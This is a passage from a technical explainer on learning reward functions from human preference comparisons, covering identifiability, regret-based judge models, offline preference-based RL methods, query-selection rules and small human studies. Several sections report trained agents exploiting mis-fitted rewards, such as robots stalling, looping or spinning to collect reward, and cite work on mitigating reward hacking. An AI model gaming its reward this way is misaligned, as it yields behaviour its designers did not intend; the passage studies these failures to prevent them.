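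Physical corrections have the same weakness. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating each push as independent, even though a person often needs several connected pushes to fix one mistake.

Neither problem necessarily requires acting or planning during fitting. If the dataset includes the order and time of the answers, the model can account for them. Jayasinghe and colleagues mention versions of the Bradley-Terry model with order effects and with scores that change over time. The loss is still a sum over stored records, but each term also depends on the date or the previous question. However, if a person's standards have changed since their last recorded answer, only new answers can reveal the change.

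## What do the answers leave undetermined?

Suppose a person's standards never change, and they answer each question as many times as the researchers like. For each pair, the algorithm would then learn the exact probability p that the person prefers τ₁. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p gives the difference between the two returns:

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one trajectory is preferred to another with probability 0.95, its total reward is higher by about 3. The answers contain no other information about the reward, so all reward functions that give the same differences on the stored pairs fit equally well. Some of these functions lead to the same best policy, but others lead to very different behaviour.

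### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant k to every return changes no prediction, because

(R(τ₁) + k) − (R(τ₂) + k) = R(τ₁) − R(τ₂).

Adding the same constant k to every trajectory's total reward is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. But a reward function scores single steps, and adding a constant c to every step adds c times the trajectory's length to the total. If both clips in every pair have 25 steps, c cancels out and can't be determined from the answers. In policy training, c cancels only if all trajectories have the same length.

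In the room with the vase, the robot receives a reward of −0.1 per step. If the fitted reward is too high by 0.2 per step, it receives 0.1 instead. The return of the 30-step detour then rises from 2 to 8, but the return for waiting until the 60th and last step to touch the far wall rises from −1 to 11, so waiting becomes the best policy.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a starker example, in which a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. If the fitted reward gives it a point per step instead, the best policy under that reward is never to reach the goal. In the paper's experiments on such tasks, fitted rewards performed catastrophically until the researchers added a workaround. They suggest this problem may be one reason other researchers often make every episode the same length.

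Comparing clips of different lengths also helps. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step changes the difference in total reward between a 20-step route and a 30-step route by 10c, so answers about that pair contain information about c. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward of every possible step, as long as people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model and the algorithm knows how consistent people's answers are.

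If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, one more ambiguity remains, called *potential shaping*. For example, a reward might give the robot 3 points for entering a doorway and subtract them when it leaves. The total for a crossing is the same with or without this bonus, so whole-trajectory comparisons can't reveal it. The bonus also doesn't change the best policy.

### Strong preferences or a consistent judge

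The answers don't determine the size of the reward weights separately from the judge's consistency. With a linear reward and a judge whose consistency is β, the probability of an answer is σ(βw·Δ), which stays the same if the weights w are doubled and β is halved. For example, if a person chooses the detour 95% of the time, the returns might differ by 3 with β = 1, or by 1 with β = 3.

Multiplying the fitted reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it keeps all the returns in the same order. The scale matters if a developer adds the fitted reward to another term, such as a hand-written penalty for using energy. Doubling the fitted reward would then halve the relative weight of the penalty.

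A judge's mistakes help determine the ratios between differences in reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning r or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if r is 11 but not if r is 9. A judge who never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so even unlimited answers about these outcomes would not show which action is better.

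A judge with β = 0.1 reveals more. They prefer safety to losing 73% of the time, and they prefer winning to safety 75% of the time if r is 11 but only 71% if r is 9. Comparing that second percentage with the 73% shows whether the gamble is worthwhile. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this works only if the judge's mistakes have the form the model assumes. Many other patterns of mistakes would not reveal these ratios.

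### Directions that no pair tests

For a linear reward, some of what remains unknown has a simple geometric description. Suppose a direction v in weight space is orthogonal to every feature difference, so v·Δ = 0 for every stored pair. Then for any number c,

(w + cv)·Δ = w·Δ + c(v·Δ) = w·Δ.

The weights can move any distance along v without changing a single prediction.

For example, in the grid with a rug that Jeon and colleagues use, the reward has three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Both paths reach the goal, so the goal entry in Δ is 0. Goal weights of 10, 0 and −10 therefore fit the answer equally well, although with a weight of −10 the robot would do better to stay away from the goal. A demonstration that reaches the goal rules out a negative weight, because the person could have shown a path that stops short of it.

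The answers don't determine the goal weight, so its value depends on choices made by the algorithm's designer. In gradient descent without a penalty, every step is a multiple of some Δ, so the component of the weight vector along v keeps its starting value. An L2 penalty pushes that component to zero, and a Bayesian method relies on the prior to set it.

An untested direction can also combine several features. Suppose that in every pair, the trajectory with two more metres of progress also spends one more second near the obstacle. Every Δ is then a multiple of (2, 1), and the direction (1, −2) is untested. The answers determine 2w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ or w₂ separately. If the robot later finds a way to make progress without going near the obstacle, the fitted reward for doing so will be partly arbitrary.

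Researchers can check for this problem before asking anyone a question, because the feature differences depend only on the recordings. With d features, testing every direction requires d linearly independent feature differences, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

### Good predictions from the wrong feature

A neural network has too many weights to check one by one, and its predictions can look excellent even when it has learned the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with three simulated robots. One moves the tip of its arm to a target, one feeds a patient with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a patient's arm.

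The researchers trained an expert policy for each task and mixed in different amounts of random action to get trajectories of varying quality. A program compared the trajectories using the true reward. The reward network learned from 52,326 comparisons, which is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. Its final test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The researchers then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

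| Task | Correct predictions on test pairs | Success with the fitted reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fitted reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so policy training was not at fault. In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network had mostly learned the signed difference, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In nearly all the recorded trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even past it, where the signed difference is lowest.

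In the reaching task, fast arm movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the recordings, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on this task. It didn't help with feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input. For scratching, adding an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch made a large difference, while more data and a larger network were not enough.

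When the reward network could not observe the food, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also could not observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

Held-out pairs didn't expose these errors because they came from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues found that one set of models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. The labels came from a program, so the experiments don't test how people judge. But they show that a learned reward can be badly wrong even when the judge follows the assumed rule exactly and gives tens of thousands of answers.

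### Do people judge by summed reward?

All of the above takes for granted that people compare the sums of rewards within the two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour. Let V(s) be the *value* of state s, which is the return that the best policy would collect from there on. If actions have predictable results, then

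regret(τ) = V(start) − (R(τ) + V(end)).

The probability of preferring τ₁ is σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)). If outcomes are random, regret depends on each action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and loses a point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

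| Clip | Summed reward | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

People choose the clip of the robot approaching the goal 98% of the time if they judge by regret, but only half the time if they judge by summed reward. The regret model could also explain why many people would rather see a robot back away from a vase than stand idle, even if backing away has the lower summed reward.

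The researchers compared the models on 1,812 preferences from their delivery study, in which people had learned the game's rewards before judging. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. Pure guessing gives 0.69. The regret model clearly did better, but neither model predicted people well. A model that gave every answer people chose a probability of about 57% would also have a loss of 0.57.

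With small training sets, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted with the summed-reward model, but with large training sets both always did. The researchers had added a second batch of questions specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it.

The regret model also removes some of the ambiguities. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behaviour is best, which changes the regrets and the predicted answers. The researchers proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to determine the best policies, even if the judge never makes a mistake. But each update involves some planning, because the values depend on the best policy under the current reward. The researchers approximated these values with a precomputed set of policies, so the robot still didn't have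 to act again.

### Why the wrong assumption often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why fitting summed rewards has worked so well, even if people judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes summed reward fits a score to each step so that the totals predict the answers. If the answers reflect regret, the score that fits is the *advantage*, the negative of that step's regret. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. A policy that maximises total advantage is therefore also best under the true reward.

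If a small error puts the fitted advantage of some good actions slightly above 0, a robot may be able to collect reward forever by going round in a loop. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, which also makes policy training unnecessary.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a large reward. It then faces a long wait before it can try again. People who look ahead will prefer clips that end in the intermediate state because it leads to the large reward. If the algorithm fits a reward for each state to comparisons of single moves, it learns the state's value and treats it as reward. The best policy under this learned reward stays in the intermediate state, which gives the lowest possible average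 true reward.

The two results are compatible. When both clips start in the same state, the answers don't determine any part of the score that depends only on that state. An advantage subtracts the value of the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by staying somewhere valuable. A reward that depends only on the current state can't include this subtraction, so whether the misreading is harmless depends partly on the form of reward function the researcher chose.

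### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often can't, and that this is one reason for building AI systems. If someone wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to treasure, they will prefer clips in which it heads left. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will conclude that the person likes the left edge.

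An alternative model assumes that people judge a trajectory by its *bootstrapped return*, R(τ) + V(end), where R(τ) is the summed reward and V(end) is the person's guess about future reward from the end state, which may be wrong. The algorithm fits the reward and V together. The model also covers people who judge by summed reward alone, for whom V is 0 everywhere.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated judges, who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. Fitting each judge's answers separately recovered the same reward. The typical error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after roughly 15,000 answers per judge. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 12 to 21 hours to give that many. Learning was faster with pairs of trajectories that end in the same state, because V cancels out.

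People may also take the robot's ability into account. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, a person who prefers the cautious clip could dislike fast driving or doubt that the car can manage it, and the label is the same in both cases.

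Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by how it compares with the best alternative. *SP3O* proposes a model between summed reward and regret. It includes expected future reward but assumes less knowledge of the environment than regret does.

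### Changing the question instead

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect in the same task, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. Each group had only nine people.

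Training people had a stronger effect on their answers, but it didn't always improve the reward. Ten people trained to judge by summed reward followed that model much more closely than an untrained group, but the rewards fitted to their answers led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to what summed-reward answers leave undetermined.

A simpler precaution is to compare whole trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end of the task. If actions have predictable results, the values of the start and end states cancel out of the comparison, and summed reward and regret predict the same answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for this reason.

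### Answers from several people

Pooling several people's answers can hide conflicting preferences, as in the pork tasting of 1952. Suppose 60% of raters value the detour 4 points above the direct route, and 40% value it 4 points below. The detour wins about 60% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted difference is only 0.4. A single person with a weak preference for the detour would produce the same record. Unless the data show who gave each answer, the algorithm can't distinguish a sharp disagreement from a weak preference.

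Pooling judges' answers also gives more influence to those who answer consistently. If one judge prefers the detour 95% of the time and another prefers the direct route 62% of the time, about two-thirds of their pooled answers favor the detour. The first judge may care more about the choice or may make fewer mistakes.

With three or more options, pooled preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank routes from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce all three majorities, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the routes equal returns, although each person has a clear favourite.

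There is evidence that real raters differ in this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research on language models in which raters were largely free to interpret principles such as helpfulness, and their judgements often varied. It also cites a warning that combining divergent judgements can be unstable and unfair.

Storing an anonymous identifier for each rater lets researchers fit a separate reward for each person or group, though each fit then has fewer answers. Showing people some pairs twice, well apart, helps distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, because people often change their answer when their preference is weak but rarely when it is strong.

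## How well does it work with recorded trajectories alone?

Researchers can cut clips from existing recordings, ask a person to compare them, fit the reward and train a policy on the same recordings. The robot doesn't move until they test the policy. Some of these methods have produced good policies from as few as ten comparisons. But a policy can do well on many of the standard tests with no reward information at all, and in most of the experiments a program made the comparisons instead of a person.

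### From recordings to a policy

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, described the basic method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). Newer methods have outscored it since 2023, but many of them keep its steps:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and form candidate pairs at random.
2. Get answers about a few random pairs, and fit seven reward networks with different starting values to them.
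3. Calculate how useful an answer about each remaining pair would be, and ask about the best one.
4. Add the answer to the dataset, train the networks further, and return to step 3 until the budget of questions runs out.
5. Use the fitted reward to score every recorded step, including steps that nobody compared.
6. Run an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on the scored recordings.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries an action and sees what happens. An offline algorithm has only the record, so if it overestimates an action that nobody recorded, nothing corrects the error. Most offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. In most of their experiments, Shin and colleagues used *advantage-weighted regression*, which trains the policy to copy recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

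weight = e^(A/λ).

Here A is the amount by which the return after the action exceeded the average return from that state, and λ is a positive number the researcher sets. With λ = 1, an action gets a weight of 2.7 if the return after it was 1 above the average, and 0.37 if it was 1 below.

An offline algorithm can also join parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording shows a robot going from the door to the window, and another from the window to the far wall. If both pass through the same state at the window, the algorithm can learn the whole route, even though no single recording contains it.

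### When any reward will do

If every reward is zero, A is also zero, so every recorded action gets a weight of 1 and the policy copies the recordings. Copying them is enough if they come from an expert.

Shin and colleagues checked how much this matters on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. On 17 datasets, they replaced the true reward at every step with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table gives the resulting policies' scores on five of these datasets.

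| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings of a mediocre policy | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), recordings made during training | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

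On Hopper, the average reward did slightly better than the true rewards. On ten of the 17 datasets, the better of the two substitutes fell short of the true-reward score by less than 5% of the gap between that score and the lowest score.

A constant reward can also happen to favor good behavior. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a positive reward at every step gives the longest runs the highest returns, and the algorithm copies the runs in which the robot stayed upright. A good score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm learned anything from the trajectory comparisons.

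*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) shows that training on recorded trajectories can produce good policies even when the true rewards are replaced with their negatives. The explanation is *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy by the worst value still consistent with the data. Behaviour absent from the recordings could turn out very badly, so a pessimistic algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, whatever the rewards are. If that behaviour is mostly competent, the policy will be competent too.

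Whether a dataset is a fair test of reward learning also depends on the offline algorithm. Shin and colleagues tried conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, on the HalfCheetah dataset in the table. It scored 5,603 with the true rewards, 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zero reward, so the dataset was a good test with this algorithm, although it was a poor one with the other.

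For their main comparisons, Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which substitute rewards lowered the score by about 20% or more. One of the five, which involves a robot in a kitchen, is doubtful because the scores with true and zero rewards both round to 0.3.

The problem also appears outside D4RL. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same check on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. On a task of pushing an object to a target, a zero reward scored 57.5. With ten answers, OPRIDE's own method scored 59.1 and OPRL scored 10.6, so OPRL's fitted reward did much worse than no reward. The zero-reward score needs some caution, because the paper also reports a score of 1.2 for copying the recordings on this task, and with zero rewards the algorithm should do little more than copy. On a sweeping task the reward clearly mattered, as a zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

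### New behaviour from old recordings

The mazes are a better test because their recordings show a ball rolling to randomly chosen points, while the task is to reach one fixed target. A program compared clips using the true reward, which depends on the distance to the target.

In the small maze, OPRL with 15 answers came close to the policy trained on the true rewards for a million recorded steps. In the medium maze, also with 15 answers, it got 86% of the way from a random policy to the true-reward policy. With a constant reward, the small-maze policy got 13% of the way, and the medium-maze policy did worse than random.

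OPRL also produced behaviour that no single recording showed in full. One of the researchers compared clips from an open maze and preferred those that went counter-clockwise. The recordings contained only trips between random points, but the trained policy circled the maze continuously. In another maze, the policy learned to take a longer route around a forbidden region from the answers to 25 selected questions.

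The last set of tasks used CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right under a hinged pole. The data were 1,000 recordings of random actions, each 200 steps long. Shin and colleagues trained one policy to balance the pole and two to spin it, and counted the steps on which each policy performed its task with the cart in view.

| Behaviour | Average steps out of 200 in the recordings | Average steps out of 200 after training |
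|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Balancing for 111 steps is modest, since ordinary reinforcement learning solves CartPole easily. But it is nearly five times the figure in the recordings, and the algorithm learned only from random behaviour.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

Step 3 of OPRL needs a rule for scoring pairs. The simplest is *disagreement*. If a fraction p of the reward networks give τ₁ the higher return, the score is

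p(1 − p).

With seven networks, a four-to-three split scores 12/49 (about 0.24), a six-to-one split scores 0.12, and a unanimous prediction scores 0. The formula counts only which trajectory each network ranks higher, not by how much.

*Information gain*, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues used in place of volume removal, does take account of it. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the answer "τ₁ is better", and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

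information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ),

where H is again uncertainty in bits.

*Volume removal* scores a pair by the smallest share of the candidate rewards' total probability that an answer could remove:

volume removed = min(1 − p̄, p̄).

Sadigh and colleagues, who used this rule in 2017, generated new trajectories instead of choosing recorded ones. Their program calculated two trajectories that would score highly, using a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A researcher with only recordings may not have a model accurate enough for this.

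The three rules can give very different scores to the same pair. In the table, seven networks predict the answers for two pairs. For the first pair, four networks give τ₁ a probability of 0.51 and three give it 0.49. For the second pair, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

| Rule | Nearly undecided networks | Confident networks that contradict one another |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.24 | 0.24 |
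| Volume removal | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Information gain | 0.0003 bits | 0.70 bits |

Disagreement can't separate the two pairs, and volume removal favours the one whose answer would teach the algorithm almost nothing.

All three rules are designed to improve the reward function, but a more accurate reward doesn't always change the best policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead to a dead end and have uncertain rewards between −1 and 1. Two other actions have a known reward of 0 and lead to states with high returns. A rule based on reward uncertainty would select queries about the two dead-end actions, although the best policy never takes either.

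OPRIDE therefore compares estimated values. From the answers so far, it fits two reward functions and uses offline reinforcement learning to calculate a value function for each, V₁ and V₂. It then looks for the pair with the largest

|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|.

Suppose V₁ is 8 for τ₁ and 4 for τ₂, while V₂ is 3 for τ₁ and 6 for τ₂. Then τ₁ is better by 4 under V₁ and worse by 3 under V₂, so the score is 7. Adding a constant to either value function doesn't change the score. This rule takes more computation than the others because the value functions must be trained further after every answer, but the robot doesn't have to act. Reward and policy training together took about an hour on one graphics processor.

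### Do well-chosen questions help?

The evidence is mixed for rules that target the reward. Early results from Wilson and colleagues and from Christiano and colleagues varied by task, and in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over uniform random choice on Atari games.

OPRL's results are also mixed. Shin and colleagues tested the rules on the five datasets they had selected, with a program as the judge. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true rewards gets 100.

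| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues' figures show that choosing questions by disagreement did clearly worse than choosing them at random on the traffic task, although they conclude that it did better on all five tasks. Each score is an average of only three runs. They recalculated the averages for most tasks, giving the middle run four times the weight of each of the others. The lead of disagreement over random choice then fell from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah, so much of the apparent benefit on those two tasks came from one or two unusual runs. The lead fell from 15.3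 to 6.7 in the small maze and grew on the kitchen task.

The choice of offline algorithm also mattered. With conservative Q-learning, random questions scored higher than questions chosen by disagreement in both mazes (87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1). Choosing questions by information gain gave the highest score in the medium maze, 115.4, although with advantage-weighted regression it had done no better there than random questions.

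A more accurate reward function didn't guarantee a better policy. On the traffic task, the reward function fitted to disagreement questions correctly predicted 88% of held-out answers, compared with 84% for random questions, but it led to the worse policy.

Choosing questions by value looks more promising. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared three ways of selecting ten questions on seven robot-arm tasks. They trained the policy the same way each time, and a program judged the comparisons. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement and 83 with questions chosen by value differences. Much of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. On those, value differences scored about 79 and the other two methods scored below 30. On the other five tasks, value differences averaged 85 and random questions 73.

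Ten answers may be too few for choosing questions by the networks' disagreement to help. In this comparison, OPRL trained its seven networks on a single random answer before it started choosing questions. Shin and colleagues had already seen a smaller benefit on HalfCheetah when they began with 25 random answers than with 50, and they suggest that 25 were too few to make the networks' disagreement informative. The benefit was also smaller with 100, probably because the learned reward was already good.

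On a wider set of ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged more than 65 points with ten answers, and OPRL averaged 30. *Information Directed Reward Learning*, a 2021 method that also selects questions relevant to the best policy, averaged 57. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE's lead over the 2021 method was smaller, 56.8 to 52.8.

Part of OPRIDE's advantage comes from how it trains the policy. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where its value estimates differ most, which reduces the influence of distant rewards. A reward ten such steps away counts for about 3% of its size instead of 90%, so errors in the fitted reward are less likely to add up.

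More answers still helped on some tasks. On a hammering task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50 with 10 answers to 76 with 20, but only to 80 with 100.

### Comparing trajectories that nobody recorded

A set of recorded trajectories may not contain the most useful comparison. For example, if the robot passes the vase on the left in every recording, no pair can show whether the person would prefer it to pass on the right.

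*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that generates trajectories missing from the recordings. It fits a dynamics model to the recordings, runs policies inside the model, and has the person compare the simulated trajectories. It chooses what to simulate using optimistic estimates of the reward, so the comparisons cover behaviour that could still turn out to be the best.

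For the final policy it is pessimistic. It looks for the policy with the highest average of

R̂(τ) − u_R(τ) − u_T(τ),

where R̂ is the fitted return. The term u_R is the largest difference between the returns that plausible reward functions give to τ, and u_T is a similar allowance for errors in the dynamics model. Suppose a familiar route has a fitted return of 10 and allowances of 1 and 1, while an unfamiliar shortcut has a fitted return of 14 and allowances of 4 and 5. The route scores 8 and the shortcut 5, so the algorithm picks the route.

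Pace and colleagues report that Sim-OPRL did better than OPRL in several environments. But Sim-OPRL needs a model good enough to produce trajectories worth judging, and the person has to be able to see those trajectories. OPRL has a practical advantage here because its clips only need replaying.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) uses no recorded trajectories at all. Its method, EARS, uses a linear reward and represents each imagined trajectory only as a list of feature values.

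Two language models first discuss the task, one in the role of someone with a stake in the outcome and the other as a facilitator. They write a small set of features as code and estimate a plausible range for each. For a pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then draws random values within these ranges to create a choice between two outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more under a looser one. The outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

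If the judge never makes mistakes, the program scores each candidate pair by finding the smallest and largest values of w·Δ among the weights that fit all the earlier answers. If their signs differ, the answer is still unknown, and the score is the gap between them. If they have the same sign, the answer is already known and the score is 0.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two different true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 simulated trajectories, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. In one test, a language model judged the imagined pairs from a written description of the goals. They compared this with having a language model write the reward function directly from the same description. EARS did better in nine of twelve comparisons. On one version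 of the insulin task, EARS scored 0.85 and the directly written reward scored 0.27. On one version of the pandemic task, with a description like one a careful person might write, both methods ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

In another test, a program based on the true reward answered the comparison questions. EARS needed far fewer answers than a neural network trained on comparisons of real trajectories. That network had to learn from raw observations, while EARS had a few features designed for the task, so the features may explain much of the difference. When the researchers drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead, the results were much worse. They also fitted the answering program to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring, which may have helped EARS.

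Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had no human participants and didn't train policies on the learned rewards. They leave open whether people can make sense of imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

### Getting more from the recordings before asking

Recorded trajectories contain a lot of information about how the world works, even if nobody has labelled which behaviour is better. Two papers from June 2026 use this information in different ways.

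Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, do most of the policy training before anyone answers a question. They train two networks on the recordings, F and B, each of which produces a list of numbers. The product

F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′)

estimates how much time the robot will spend in state s′ taking action a′ if it starts in state s with action a and then follows the policy labelled z. Later visits count for less.

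The numbers in B can serve as the features of a linear reward. A segment's feature vector is the average of B over its steps, and the weights are fitted to the answers by logistic regression, which is a convex problem. If B is suitably scaled, the fitted weight vector w is also the label of a policy that does well under that reward. In each state, this policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, w)·w. The researchers describe the method as avoiding a reward model, although w still defines a linear reward. In the full version, they also adjust F and B to fit the answers, which makes the problem non-convex.

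They mostly avoided D4RL because a policy's success there may depend little on the reward. Their 16 simulated tasks used recordings of a robot exploring without a goal, and a program answered 2,000 comparison questions per task.

| Robot, averaged over four tasks | OPRL | Fixed networks | Adjusted networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
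| Point moving to a goal | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The fixed networks did much worse than OPRL on the goal-reaching tasks, so preparing the networks in advance isn't always enough. Even the adjusted version scored only 6 when the goal was in the bottom right corner, which the recorded trajectories rarely visit. On the four-legged robot, cutting the answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

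In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a few judgments from people or programs to label thousands of other pairs of clips automatically. A network already trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers. *Optimal transport* then matches the judged clips to the unjudged ones so that the lists of matched clips are as close as possible overall.

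The matches can be partial. Suppose there is one answered pair, with winner W and loser L, and two new clips, A and B. The matching links W to A with strength 0.4 and to B with 0.1, and L to A with 0.1 and to B with 0.4. The evidence that A is better than B is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

A perfect match would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the evidence is at 60% of its maximum. With several answered pairs, the program adds up the evidence from all of them. It keeps only the automatic labels with strong evidence, then fits a reward to these and the real labels together.

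These extra labels don't come from the person. They are based on the assumption that people judge similar-looking clips the same way. That assumption could fail if the person cares about something video hardly shows, such as how firmly a robot grips a glass.

Luu and colleagues report an average success rate of 68% on four robot-arm tasks, with a program answering ten comparisons. The rate was 31% without the automatic labels and 71% with the true rewards. The best alternative, a 2024 method that arranges clips in ranked lists, did almost as well, at 64%. Luu and colleagues also report large gains on D4RL walking and hopping tasks, but give no scores for a zero reward on those tasks.

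### Results with real people

Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach OPRL a goal in the medium maze. The reward networks couldn't retrain fast enough between questions, so each person answered 100 random questions, and the researchers then picked 15 of the answers to train on. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 134.6. Policies trained on people's answers averaged 119.8 over the six people when the 15 were picked at random and 117.3 when they were picked by disagreement. When the researchers picked 15 from all 600 answers pooled together, the two methods scored 122.5 and 122.6. All six people also taught the agent to circle the open maze. The study shows that people's answers can be good enough, but not that choosing by disagreement saves them any work.

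For OPRIDE, 15 people with gaming experience compared clips from five Atari games, each answering 50 questions per game. That could mean up to 750 answers per game, compared with ten in the robot simulations. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games, including 257 in Breakout, compared with 126 for OPRL and 154 for the 2021 method. The games also test the method on images, while the robot tasks gave it exact positions and speeds.

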